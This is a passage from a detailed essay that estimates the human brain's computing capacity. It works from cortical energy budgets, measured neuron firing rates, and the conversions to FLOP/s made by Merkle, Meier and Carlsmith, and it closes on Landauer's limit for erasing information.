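*Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, puts the sodium that enters during a spike at 25% above the theoretical minimum. This is an overlap factor of 1.25, where Lennie used 4. With his other inputs unchanged, the estimated firing rate rises to 0.23 spikes per second. A factor of 2, which is closer to the recordings from pyramidal cells' axons, gives 0.20.

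Lennie's synapse count may also be too high. His figure of 17,500 synapses per neuron, multiplied by 19 billion neurons, gives about 330 trillion synapses in the cortex. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* cites a 2001 count, based on the brains of five young men, that found 164 trillion. Using the same number of neurons, that is about 8,600 synapses per neuron.

Both changes reduce the energy each spike uses, but the higher release probability that Karbowski favours increases it. *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex*, a 2026 review, also describes human cortical synapses as releasing transmitter with high probability. The table combines the three changes and holds the energy left for spikes at Lennie's figure.

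| Overlap factor | Synapses per neuron | Synapses that release transmitter | Pump's ATP per spike | Spikes per neuron per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17,500 | 50% | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 0.16 |
| 1.25 | 17,500 | 50% | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 0.23 |
| 4 | 8,600 | 50% | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 0.22 |
| 1.25 | 8,600 | 50% | 0.9 × 10⁹ | 0.38 |
| 1.25 | 17,500 | 80% | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 0.15 |
| 1.25 | 8,600 | 80% | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 0.27 |

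The effects of more efficient spikes and more reliable synapses almost exactly cancel out, so two decades of revisions to the biophysics have changed Lennie's result little. The revisions don't change the subtraction, so they don't resolve whether the true firing rate is nearer 0.2 or 1 spike per second.

### What a higher rate would cost

Lennie also calculated how much energy the cortex would need at higher firing rates. Ten times the sustainable rate, or 1.6 spikes per neuron per second, would more than double the cortex's energy use. At 1.8 spikes, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. If every neuron fired 100 times a second, the cortex would need 79 times its normal energy supply, or roughly 700 watts from glucose.

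These limits are more reliable than the figure of 0.16 because they hardly depend on the subtraction. One more spike per neuron per second adds about 80% to the cortex's energy use, whatever the starting rate. But the limits do depend on how much energy a spike uses. With the lowest energy per spike in the table above, the average rate would have to exceed 4 spikes per second before the cortex used more than the brain's normal energy supply. Under Lennie's own low-energy assumptions, that limit is 3.1.

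Lennie takes ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, a rate of 50 per second, as a strong signal. The energy supply can then support a strong signal in only 1 neuron in 312, if every other neuron is silent. Any background firing lowers that fraction.

A busy region can support more firing by drawing on energy that other regions aren't using. Lennie estimated that the 50% rise in the visual cortex's glucose use would let between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 of its neurons fire 50 times a second. The second figure assumes that neurons there already fire 3 times a second at rest, as his laboratory had found in lightly anaesthetised macaques. Both figures assume that ATP production rises as much as glucose use does. If it rises by only about 10%, the increase supports just 0.13 more spikes per neuron per second, enough for 1 more neuron in 400 to fire 50 times a second.

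The same arithmetic weakens the argument that steady energy use means steady spiking. If mental effort raises the cortex's ATP use by 5%, the extra energy is enough, on Lennie's figures, for 0.06 more spikes per neuron per second on top of 0.16, an increase of about 40%. If spikes take as small a share of the energy as he calculated, whole-brain measurements are a poor guide to how much spiking varies.

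### Sparse coding

A brain that has energy for only a few spikes benefits from representing things with few active neurons, which is called sparse coding. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow had proposed such codes for different reasons in the 1960s and 1970s.

William Levy and Robert Baxter worked out the energy argument in 1996. In its simplest form, each neuron is either active or silent, and an active one uses c times as much energy as a silent one. If a fraction p of neurons is active, the information per neuron is

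H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and the energy per neuron is (1 − p) + c × p. With half the neurons active, the population carries the most information, one bit per neuron, but it also uses a lot of energy. The value of p that gives the most information per unit of energy satisfies

p = (1 − p)^c

If active and silent neurons use the same amount of energy, the best fraction of neurons to have active is a half. If an active neuron uses 10 times as much energy as a silent one (c = 10), the best fraction is about 16%, and at c = 100 it is about 3%. In that last case, a population with 3% of its neurons active carries about a fifth as much information as one with half of them active, but uses less than a tenth of the energy.

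Lennie calculated that ten spikes in 200 milliseconds use more than 100 times as much energy as maintaining the resting potential over the same period, which puts the best fraction of active neurons at about 3%. He got a similar answer, 1–4%, using a model from *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. The model estimates how a group of neurons can represent between 100 and 1,000 different things with the least energy.

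Even this efficient code uses more energy than the cortex can supply everywhere at once. With 3% of neurons firing at 50 spikes per second, the average rate would be 1.5 spikes per second, about ten times the sustainable rate, so only about a tenth of the cortex could run the code at any moment. Lennie infers that the brain needs a mechanism for directing energy to where a task requires it. He connects this with local control of blood flow, which functional MRI detects, and with attention, which psychologists had long seen as an adaptation to a limited capacity for processing information. He also suggests measuring a task's difficulty by how much cortex it activates. The theory shows that sparse codes save energy, but not that the cortex uses them for that reason.

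Lennie wrote that the energy needed for spikes might limit substantial activity to fewer than 1% of neurons at a time. Zimmer (2003), in *10% Myth, 1% Fact?*, warned against treating this as a new version of the old claim that people use only 10% of their brains. The estimate covers neurons strongly active at one moment, and different neurons are active at other moments. The quiet neurons are also in use, because the pattern in a sparse code depends on which neurons stay silent as well as which ones fire, and activating every neuron would destroy the information it carries.

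### What electrodes record

When surgeons open the skull to treat epilepsy or remove a tumour, researchers can record from single neurons. For *High-density single-unit human cortical recordings using the Neuropixels probe*, Chung, Sellers and colleagues (2022) inserted a thin silicon probe with 960 contacts into cortex that the surgeon was about to remove. In eight patients they isolated 596 probable single neurons, with a median firing rate of 0.91 spikes per second. The middle half of the neurons fired between 0.50 and 1.69 times a second.

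The median can't be compared directly with Lennie's estimate, because an energy budget limits the mean. Firing rates usually have a long upper tail, so a few fast-firing neurons pull the mean above the median. If the logarithms of the rates in this sample follow a bell curve (a lognormal distribution), the sample's quartiles imply a mean of about 1.4 spikes per second, nearly nine times Lennie's figure. Two of the patients were under anaesthetic and another was asleep.

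Other human recordings vary widely. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* reviews them for comparison with laboratory-grown tissue and gives typical cortical means of 0.1 to 1.4 spikes per second, though some studies report 4 to 7. In one study of sleeping people, pyramidal cells fired about 0.3 times a second and interneurons about 2. By Lennie's figures, pyramidal cells make up 85–90% of the cortex's neurons. If the rest fired at the same rate as those interneurons, the overall mean would be about 0.5 spikes per second.

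A larger sample comes from *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* (2024), in which people with implanted electrodes navigated a virtual environment. The median firing rate was 2.0 spikes per second across 1,854 recordings, and 3.4 in the superior temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex on the side of the brain. Five of Chung and colleagues' eight patients had the probe in the same strip, yet the median across their whole sample was only about a quarter of the 3.4 found there. Differences between the patients' states may explain part of the gap. The method may also contribute, because the navigation study counted "multi-units", signals that mix the spikes of several neurons and so overstate a single neuron's firing rate.

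Brown, Okorokova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Density Multi-Depth Human Recordings Using 45 mm Long Neuropixels Probes*, recorded from nine patients with a Neuropixels probe long enough to reach the hippocampus and the deep folds of the cortex. A single probe can now sample more regions, but like any electrode outside the cell, it can detect a neuron only when the neuron fires.

### The neurons that electrodes miss

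This makes recorded averages too high. The traditional method raises them further, because the experimenter slowly advances a metal electrode until it picks up vigorous spiking. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, a 2022 review, points out that hundreds of neurons lie within the electrode's range of about 50 µm, so the need to search at all suggests that fast-firing neurons are uncommon. "Hundreds" looks too high for people, since at Lennie's density of 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a sphere of that radius holds only about 20. Even so, 20 is far more than an electrode usually detects.

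Shoham and colleagues' 2006 review, *How silent is the brain*, called the missing cells "dark neurons", by analogy with dark matter. They estimated that at least 90% of neurons are too quiet for electrodes to detect easily. Engineers who design brain implants had found the same shortfall and usually blamed damage from the electrode. *Commonly Overlooked Factors in Biocompatibility Studies of Neural Implants* describes another explanation, that the neurons are healthy but the brain doesn't have enough energy to keep many of them firing. This explanation relies on the energy estimate, so anyone who accepts it because of the estimate can't also count the missing neurons as independent evidence for the estimate.

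Better evidence comes from methods that find a neuron by physical contact. In cell-attached recording, a glass pipette presses against the cell's membrane, which lets experimenters find neurons that hardly ever fire. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador, 2008) used this method on 145 neurons in awake rats. Some fired less than once in 100 seconds when no sound was playing, while 16% of neurons produced half of all spikes. A sound typically drove fewer than 5% of neurons strongly at any instant. The quiet cells could fire faster, since most neurons at some point fired two spikes less than 10 milliseconds apart.

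This is sparse activity, but the average is not low. The median rate without sound was 2.8 spikes per second and the mean was 4.9, slightly above the 4 that Attwell and Laughlin assumed for rats. A population can therefore contain many near-silent neurons and still have a mean thirty times Lennie's figure for people. (The method has its own possible bias, towards cells that are easy to attach to.)

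Some of the difference between rats and people is expected, because a human neuron, by Lennie's figures, uses 3.3 times as much energy as a rat's on each spike and 2.6 times as much on its resting potential, from about the same energy supply. But the two firing rates, 4 and 0.16, differ by a factor of 25, and the higher energy use per spike explains only a factor of 3.3. The remaining factor of about 7.5 comes from how much energy the two budgets leave for spikes, which is again the result of the uncertain subtraction.

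It is also easy to overestimate how many neurons are silent. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports that 163 of 190 cells recorded by a similar touch method were silent as rats explored, though a small injected current readily made them fire. Those cells are in a part of the hippocampus known for low activity, so the result may not apply to the cortex. Neuroskeptic (2019), in *Silent Neurons*, was unconvinced by the stronger claim that most of the brain's neurons never fire. A cell that fires once every few minutes, or only in response to one specific thing, can look permanently silent in a short experiment. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, a 2013 survey, gives less than one spike every ten seconds as an example of "effectively silent", a threshold not far below the average rate that Lennie thought the cortex could sustain.

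### How far the two kinds of evidence agree

Chung and colleagues' recordings give a rough idea of how much the undetected neurons matter. Suppose the probe can detect any neuron within 50 µm of its centre line. About 800 neurons would then be within range across the 2.5 mm thickness of the cortex, but an average recording detected 54. If all the undetected cells were silent, the true mean firing rate would be about 0.1 spikes per second. If they fired like the detected ones, and the probe missed them because of distance, damage or electrical noise, the mean would be about 1.4 spikes per second. The true mean is presumably between these two values.

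The energy estimates cover nearly the same range, from roughly 0.15 spikes per second with Lennie's subtraction to 1.25 if spikes and synapses used all the cortex's ATP. Both kinds of evidence therefore count against the 5 to 50 spikes per second that popular accounts often give as typical, but neither is precise enough to distinguish 0.16 from 1. The recordings agree with Lennie's exact figure only if about nine-tenths of the neurons near an electrode are practically silent.

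AI Impacts combined the two kinds of evidence into a best guess of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second for the average neuron in the human brain. For the recordings, it took averages of 3–4 spikes per second in cats and 14–18 in macaques and divided them by ten to allow for silent neurons, which gave 0.3–1.8. Dividing by ten is the doubtful step, because Hromádka and colleagues sampled neurons in rats without regard to activity and still found a mean of several spikes per second.

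AI Impacts extended Lennie's estimate from the cortex to the whole brain by assuming that energy use is proportional to volume times firing rate. If the cortex has 80% of the brain's volume and uses 44% of its energy, Lennie's cortical rate of 0.16 spikes per second gives a whole-brain average of 0.8 × 0.16 ÷ 0.44, or 0.29. A cortical rate of 1 would give 1.8. But the 80% comes from Heinz Stephan's measurements, which probably include the white matter under the cortex, while the 44% depends on Lennie's much smaller figure for the cortex's volume. Using Lennie's figure for both, about 37% of the brain, lowers the averages to 0.13 and 0.84.

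AI Impacts says it has little confidence in this extrapolation, and firing rates in the cerebellum give reason for doubt. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* puts the spontaneous rate of the cerebellum's numerous granule cells at about 0.5 spikes per second, three times the rate Lennie estimates cortical neurons can sustain.

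## Turning spikes into operations per second

Merkle's 1989 estimate is the most direct way to convert watts to operations per second, and its answer is plausible partly because two of its errors cancel out.

### Merkle's millimetre steps

Merkle's basic operation is a nerve impulse travelling about a millimetre along a myelinated axon, from one gap in the myelin to the next. He treats each step as the discharge and recharge of a capacitor:

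- membrane at the gap: 30 µm² at 1 µF/cm² = 3 × 10⁻¹³ farads
- myelinated stretch: twice as much, or 6 × 10⁻¹³ farads
- energy per step: ½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ F × (0.11 V)² = 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules
- steps per second: 10 W ÷ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ J = 2 × 10¹⁵

Merkle rounded the textbook figure of 25 watts down to 10 because much of the brain's energy doesn't go toward useful computing. He chose a kind of axon that uses little energy and has small gaps, so that the result would be an upper bound, and he thought it unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

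Merkle's formula gives the energy stored in the capacitor, which is less than the energy the cell uses to restore it. Later energy budgets count sodium ions instead. By that method, a step lets in at least 620,000 ions, and pumping them out takes about 210,000 ATP, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. That is three times Merkle's figure, even assuming that the sodium and potassium currents don't overlap.

To turn steps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses, which textbooks didn't give. He reasoned that a person recognises an image in about 100 milliseconds, enough time for at most 100 synapses in a row at one millisecond each. In that time the signal travels perhaps 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a bit further. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so 2 × 10¹⁵ steps are also 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations.

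This argument gives an estimate of how many synapses a signal crosses in sequence. But the number of operations depends on the total number of synapses each spike reaches, and a spike reaches thousands at nearly the same time.

Merkle also made two estimates that don't use energy. He first multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second. For the second, he started with the retina, which sends its output along about a million axons. He allowed 10,000 additions per second for each axon, or 10¹⁰ for the whole retina. He then multiplied by 100 to 10,000, because the brain has that many times as many neurons as the retina, and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second. From all three estimates, he concluded that the brain's raw power lies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ operations per second.

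### The same sum with cortical figures

Most of the cortex's synapses are on thin unmyelinated axons, which use far more energy per millimetre than myelinated ones. With an overlap factor of 4, a millimetre of Lennie's 0.3 µm axon uses about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules per spike, over 100 times Merkle's figure. But Lennie gives each neuron 17,500 synapses on 100 mm of axon, or about 175 per millimetre. The energy per synapse is therefore 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, close to Merkle's 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, because Merkle underestimated the energy and the number of synapses per millimetre by similar factors.

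(The figure for unmyelinated axons is easy to get wrong. Sandberg gives 5 nanojoules per centimetre, which is about 800 times Lennie's value and would suit an axon a quarter of a millimetre thick, nearer to a squid's than a person's.)

Lennie's figures also give the number of synaptic events in the cortex:

1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 0.16 spikes per second × 17,500 synapses = 5 × 10¹³ per second

This is about one-fortieth of Merkle's estimate for the whole brain. Most of the gap comes from how much power each author assigns to spikes. Merkle gives all of his 10 watts to nerve impulses, while Lennie's budget leaves 0.6 watts of ATP, about 17 times less, for everything connected with spikes in the cortex. The rest comes from the energy per event. A synaptic event uses about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, roughly twice Merkle's figure, when the currents in the receiving cell and the recycling of transmitter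 are included.

The estimated number of synaptic events per second varies less than the estimated firing rate. The revisions to the overlap factor, the synapse count and the chance of release moved the sustainable rate between 0.15 and 0.38 spikes per second. Over the same combinations, the cortex has between 4 × 10¹³ and 8 × 10¹³ synaptic events per second. This range is narrower because a neuron with fewer synapses can fire more often but reaches fewer cells with each spike. Uncertainty about the share of energy left for spikes affects the event count more than these revisions do. If the average rate is near 1 spike per second, the cortex has about 3 × 10¹⁴ events per second. Even if it used all its ATP for spikes and synapses, it could sustain only about 4 × 10¹⁴.

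These totals count every arrival of a spike at a synapse, including those that release no transmitter. Excluding those would halve Lennie's figure, but a simulation that reproduced the failures would still have to compute, for each arrival, whether transmitter was released.

### Meier's division of 20 watts

Sandberg reports a calculation that he heard the physicist Karlheinz Meier give at a seminar, which splits the brain's power evenly between spikes and synapses:

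- 10¹¹ neurons × 1 spike per second × 10⁻¹⁰ J = 10 W
- 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 event per second × 10⁻¹⁴ J = 10 W

Meier's energy per operation is reasonable. Lennie's figures give 7 × 10⁻¹¹ joules for carrying a spike through a cortical neuron and 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules for the synaptic part of an event. But Meier allots too much energy to these operations, because he divides up the 20 watts of glucose instead of the 10 watts of ATP and leaves nothing for resting potentials or housekeeping. If spikes and synapses got 13% of the ATP throughout the brain, as they do in Lennie's budget for the cortex, Meier's energy per operation would allow about 0.07 spikes per neuron per second and a total of 7 × 10¹³ synaptic events per second. The match with 20 watts therefore doesn't confirm that neurons fire once a second.

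The same check exposes Merkle's count of 10¹⁶ synapse operations. At 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules each, they would need 110 watts of ATP.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith starts from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in the brain and an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. He then allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each event, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

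The lower figure counts only the single addition in the simplest model. The upper figure is meant to include what happens after the spike arrives. Channels in the receiving cell open and close over some milliseconds, so a spike's effect rises and fades, and whether two inputs add up depends on how their effects overlap in time. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose 2010 estimate Carlsmith uses as a guide, allowed 40 FLOPs for this. Carlsmith rounds up to 100 to leave room for processes he may have missed.

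Two other jobs get their own allowances. A neuron has to "decide" whether to fire, and it has to learn.

| Part of the model | Basis | Low (FLOP/s) | High (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic transmission | 1 to 100 FLOPs per event | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |
| Firing decisions | 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |
| Learning | Under 1 to 100 FLOPs per event | Under 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

In Carlsmith's estimate, firing decisions need as much arithmetic as synapses, even though the brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron. This is because Carlsmith counts synapses only when a spike arrives, but updates neurons at regular intervals whether or not they fire. With one-millisecond steps, these updates happen 1,000 to 10,000 times as often as spikes, which makes up for the smaller number of neurons.

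Carlsmith bases his low estimate for firing decisions on a simple threshold function, computed every 10 milliseconds. His middle estimate uses a model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns with 13 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. His high estimate uses the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which simulates the ion currents and needs 1,200 FLOPs per neuron per millisecond. Carlsmith thinks this model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require.

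The simplest learning rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on its two sides, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. Training methods like those used for artificial neural networks roughly double the arithmetic of running the network. New synapses grow so rarely that they add almost nothing to the total. But nobody knows how the brain learns, and Carlsmith calls this one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

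Adding the three rows would give 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith ignores the factor of three because he did not work out the rows independently. He began with one FLOP per event and then checked that two extra orders of magnitude would cover the complications, so the close agreement between the rows is not evidence that the range is right. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software.

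### Which part of the range comes from energy

Carlsmith's range for synaptic transmission spans a factor of 10,000. A factor of 10 comes from the number of synapses, another 10 from the firing rate and 100 from the FLOPs per event. The energy budget directly constrains only the firing rate, though it also limits which combinations of firing rate and synapse count are possible. If each event uses as much energy as Lennie estimated, 10¹⁵ synapses receiving one spike a second would use 11 watts, more than all the brain's ATP can supply. Either the very top of the range for events per second is too high, or real events use less energy than Lennie estimated. The energy budget doesn't rule out the bottom of the range, since a brain can do less than its energy supply allows.

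The number of FLOPs per event depends on how the event is modelled, and this choice matters a great deal even in the retina, which physiologists understand fairly well. Merkle allowed 10,000 additions per second for each of the retina's output cells. Carlsmith examined two neural networks that predict these cells' spikes from natural images and film, and they need roughly 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell. The estimates differ by a factor of at least 1,000, and measuring the retina's energy use would not help to choose between them. The networks do a harder job, since they predict spikes while Merkle required only edge detection, but it is unclear which of these jobs the rest of the brain needs done.

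Carlsmith uses energy in one argument about converting spikes to operations. By his reading of Lennie, more than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, so learning and everything else use less than half. If operations are proportional to energy use, including learning should less than double the number needed for signalling alone. He gives this argument little weight, because a physical process that uses hardly any energy can take an enormous number of FLOPs to simulate.

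### From the cortex to the whole brain

Carlsmith takes a range of firing rates based largely on Lennie's estimate for the cortex and applies it to every synapse in the brain. But most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only about four inputs each. If all 10¹¹ neurons had 17,500 synapses, like Lennie's cortical neuron, the brain would have 1.75 × 10¹⁵ synapses, well above the usual estimates.

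To extend the cortical estimate to the whole brain, it is safer to scale by energy use than by number of neurons. The cortex uses about 44% of the brain's energy. If the other regions use the same share of their energy on synaptic events, and the same energy per event, the whole brain has 5 × 10¹³ ÷ 0.44, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁴, events per second. With a cortical rate of 1 spike per second, it has about 8 × 10¹⁴. Both assumptions are doubtful for the cerebellum, but it uses only around a tenth of the brain's energy, so even a large error there would have a limited effect on the total. White matter uses energy but has few synapses, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower.

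Carlsmith allows the same number of operations per second for each neuron's firing decisions, so about four-fifths of the total goes to the cerebellum, which has about that share of the brain's neurons. He considered leaving the cerebellum out, since a few people born without one are reported to have only mild impairments. He kept it because others are badly affected, and because he wanted a figure that would cover every task a brain can do, including those that depend on fine movement.

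### More computation in each event

Energy limits how many events can occur but not how much computation each one involves, which is the main weakness of any estimate that starts from energy. Three factors could raise the figure: updates between spikes, signals too small to cause a spike, and computation in the dendrites.

Counting operations only when spikes arrive assumes that a synapse needs no computation between them. Many brain simulations instead update everything at fixed intervals. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and a step of one millisecond, even one FLOP per synapse per step comes to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Such updates would be necessary if learning depended on chemical variables that keep changing between spikes, but they are only a programming convenience if a synapse's weight stays constant until the next spike. Programs can also avoid some of the computation for neurons. Paul Christiano,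 an adviser on Carlsmith's report, suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over many steps and then computing its whole output for that period at once.

Voltage changes below the firing threshold can carry information too. In some neurons, the voltage in the axon affects how much transmitter the next spike releases. Some cells early in the sensory pathways release transmitter continuously without firing. Neurons also have electrical synapses, where current passes directly from one cell to the next. If these need updating every millisecond while ordinary synapses receive one spike a second, one electrical synapse for every 1,000 ordinary ones would double the number of operations per second. Carlsmith leaves such signals out of his total, mainly because most neuroscientists treat them as secondary and much of the evidence comes from tissue in a dish. This is a reasonable assumption, but it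 depends on what neuroscientists have chosen to study.

Dendrites are the most serious of the three. In the simplest model they are wires that deliver every input to the cell body, where the inputs add up. Real dendrites contain ion channels, and several inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread over the dendritic tree. This happens partly because NMDA receptors pass current well only when the voltage around them is already raised.

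Carlsmith cites recordings in rats by Moore and colleagues (2017) in which dendrites fired spikes 5 to 10 times as often as the cell body did. Lennie estimates that the dendrites use about 1.4 × 10⁸ ATP for each spike of the neuron. If dendrites fired ten times as often as the cell body, and every dendritic spike spread through the whole dendritic tree, the nine extra spikes would increase the energy used per spike of a human neuron by more than half. The cortex would then have enough energy for fewer spikes, but each would represent more computation. Dendritic spikes that stay on one branch would use much less energy.

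Dario Amodei, who was advising on the report, argued that the tree shape of dendrites limits how many FLOPs they can add. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and passes the sum through a nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOPs, the total is 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs are instead divided among 10 branches, each of which adds up its 100 inputs and applies its own 10-FLOP function before passing the result on, the total rises only to 1,120. Because a tree can't have more branches than inputs, Carlsmith estimates that dendrites could multiply the total by at most about 11.

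This example recomputes every input at every step. If synapses need arithmetic only when a spike arrives, they need much less of it. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each active once a second, receives an average of one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If 100 branches each have to apply a 10-FLOP function every millisecond, the dendrites need 1,000 times as much arithmetic as the synapses.

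The highest figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of one large pyramidal cell. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the cell's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. When they removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Running the seven-layer network for each of 10¹¹ neurons would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

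That multiplication treats a granule cell with four inputs as if it were one of the cortex's most complex neurons. Restricting it to Lennie's 19 billion cortical cells lowers the total to 4 × 10²⁰. A smaller network might also predict a neuron's output, as Beniaguev and colleagues expected. Carlsmith adds that needing a powerful computer to predict something doesn't make that thing a powerful computer, since predicting a hurricane can also take a supercomputer. Beniaguev's team proposed a better test, which is to train a living pyramidal cell on a task thought to need a deep network, such as telling handwritten digits apart.

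The table compares some of these choices. The rows based on events use the estimate of 1.2 × 10¹⁴ events per second for the whole brain.

| Modelling choice | FLOP/s for the whole brain | Depends on the firing rate? |
|---|---|---|
| One FLOP per synaptic event | 10¹⁴ | Yes |
| 100 FLOPs per synaptic event | 10¹⁶ | Yes |
| Izhikevich's neuron model, every millisecond | 10¹⁵ | No |
| One FLOP per synapse, every millisecond | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | No |
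| Beniaguev and colleagues' network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | No |

The FLOP/s estimates in the last three rows would be the same if neurons fired ten times as often or not at all, so the energy budget's limit on firing rates doesn't constrain them.

### Recent work on single neurons

Research from 2025 and 2026 offers mixed evidence on whether the simple model of a neuron is good enough.

Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, tested the simple model on recordings from several species and brain regions. The model predicts a neuron's activity from that of the other recorded neurons, assuming that each has a separate effect and that combinations have no additional effect. It is equivalent to a standard unit in an artificial network. It accounted for most of the variability in activity, including over 90% in mouse recordings and 62% in the worm *C. elegans*.

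Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, replies that a simple description at one scale can hide complicated workings at a finer one. His example is an imaginary neuron with two branches of three inputs each. It fires with a probability of 6%, which rises by 40 percentage points for each branch whose three inputs are all active. An additive model, which assumes that the effects of the inputs simply add up, captures only 55% of the information that the separate inputs hold about the neuron's firing. It captures 81% of the information in a summary of each branch, and 99% of the information in a single variable for the whole cell. The cell is the same in each case, but the model looks better with coarser measurements because they leave out the information it misses.

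This doesn't refute Lynn's mouse result, because Dehghani's percentages are shares of whatever information survives the measurement, whereas Lynn's are shares of the neuron's total variability. If the recorded cells' separate effects explain over 90% of that total, their combinations can explain at most the remaining 10%. The larger problem is that predicting a neuron is different from replacing it. If two neurons perform the same difficult computation on the same inputs, the activity of each can be predicted very well from the other's with a single weight, but something still has to do the computation. This is a real possibility because Lynn found the neural code to be highly redundant. The result is therefore good evidence that a neuron's activity is easy to predict from its neighbours' activity, but weaker evidence that a whole brain of simple units would work.

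In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an image-recognition network using units with 4, 16 or 64 nonlinear branches. They reduced the number of units so that each version had the same number of adjustable weights and needed the same amount of arithmetic. The branched versions learned about as well as the original as long as they kept at least a quarter of its units, and none did much better. Pruning 85% of the weights to make the networks sparse, like the brain, didn't change this pattern.

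If this holds for brains, dendrites add little to an estimate that already counts every synapse. Their benefit would be that fewer cells have to signal one another, which makes sense if the brain uses far more energy on communication than on computation, as Levy and Calvert estimate. But the branches in Wu and colleagues' networks just add up their inputs and apply a function. They have nothing like the slow NMDA currents that made Beniaguev and colleagues' cell so hard to imitate.

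Units with internal memory give a different result. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes networks whose units range from simple integrators to models more complex than a cortical neuron. For a fixed number of parameters, one level of complexity per unit works best, and as that number grows, the best network has both more units and more complex ones. A network with as many parameters as the brain might therefore benefit from complex neurons, and an estimate based on synapses alone would miss what those neurons compute internally. These results from trained networks may not apply to the brain, though, partly because evolution was limited by energy and space as well as by the number of parameters.

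### Fewer operations than events

There are also good reasons to think one FLOP per event is too many. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use large groups of them to represent a quantity that a computer could store as one number. Carlsmith cites evidence that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. A program that tracked those ten quantities directly might need a small fraction of the arithmetic. He regards this as the most important question he didn't have time to investigate.

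Using fewer spikes would save the brain a lot of energy, but it could still need redundant cells, because averaging over many unreliable cells may be the most energy-efficient way for biology to get a reliable answer. Digital hardware is already reliable, so a machine could do without the extra cells even if the brain can't.

The saving could be greater still for tasks that people do in a roundabout way. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer almost no time. Simulating every neuron of the person doing the sorting would take vastly more computation than sorting the list directly.

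Carlsmith finds the case for lower figures stronger than the case for higher ones, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than that it is necessary. He uses the V100, a graphics processor that can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, to show how counting parts can mislead. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked, and allowed one FLOP per transistor per cycle, would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high.

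A chip's power alone isn't enough to determine its computing capacity. Dividing that power by the energy of one transistor switching gives the number of switches per second, just as dividing the cortex's power by the energy of one synaptic event gives the number of events per second. Working out the chip's capacity also requires knowing that it takes a great many transistors to multiply two numbers. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for the brain, or even whether a useful operation takes more or less than one synaptic event.

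## Setting a ceiling from the physics of erasing information

Modellers choose how many FLOPs a synaptic event is worth, so counting events can't set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. A law of physics might set one if it fixed the minimum energy that computing takes. Some physical limits are too loose to help. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a computer weighing one kilogram and filling one litre, a little smaller than a brain, could perform up to 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, though its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Carlsmith uses a more informative limit, based on the minimum energy needed to erase information.

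### Why erasing a bit takes energy

To erase a bit is to reset a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that this must give off heat. Before the reset, the cell could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of states a system could be in, so halving that number lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the cell and its surroundings can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. The heat they absorb equals their entropy gain times their temperature, T, so erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy.

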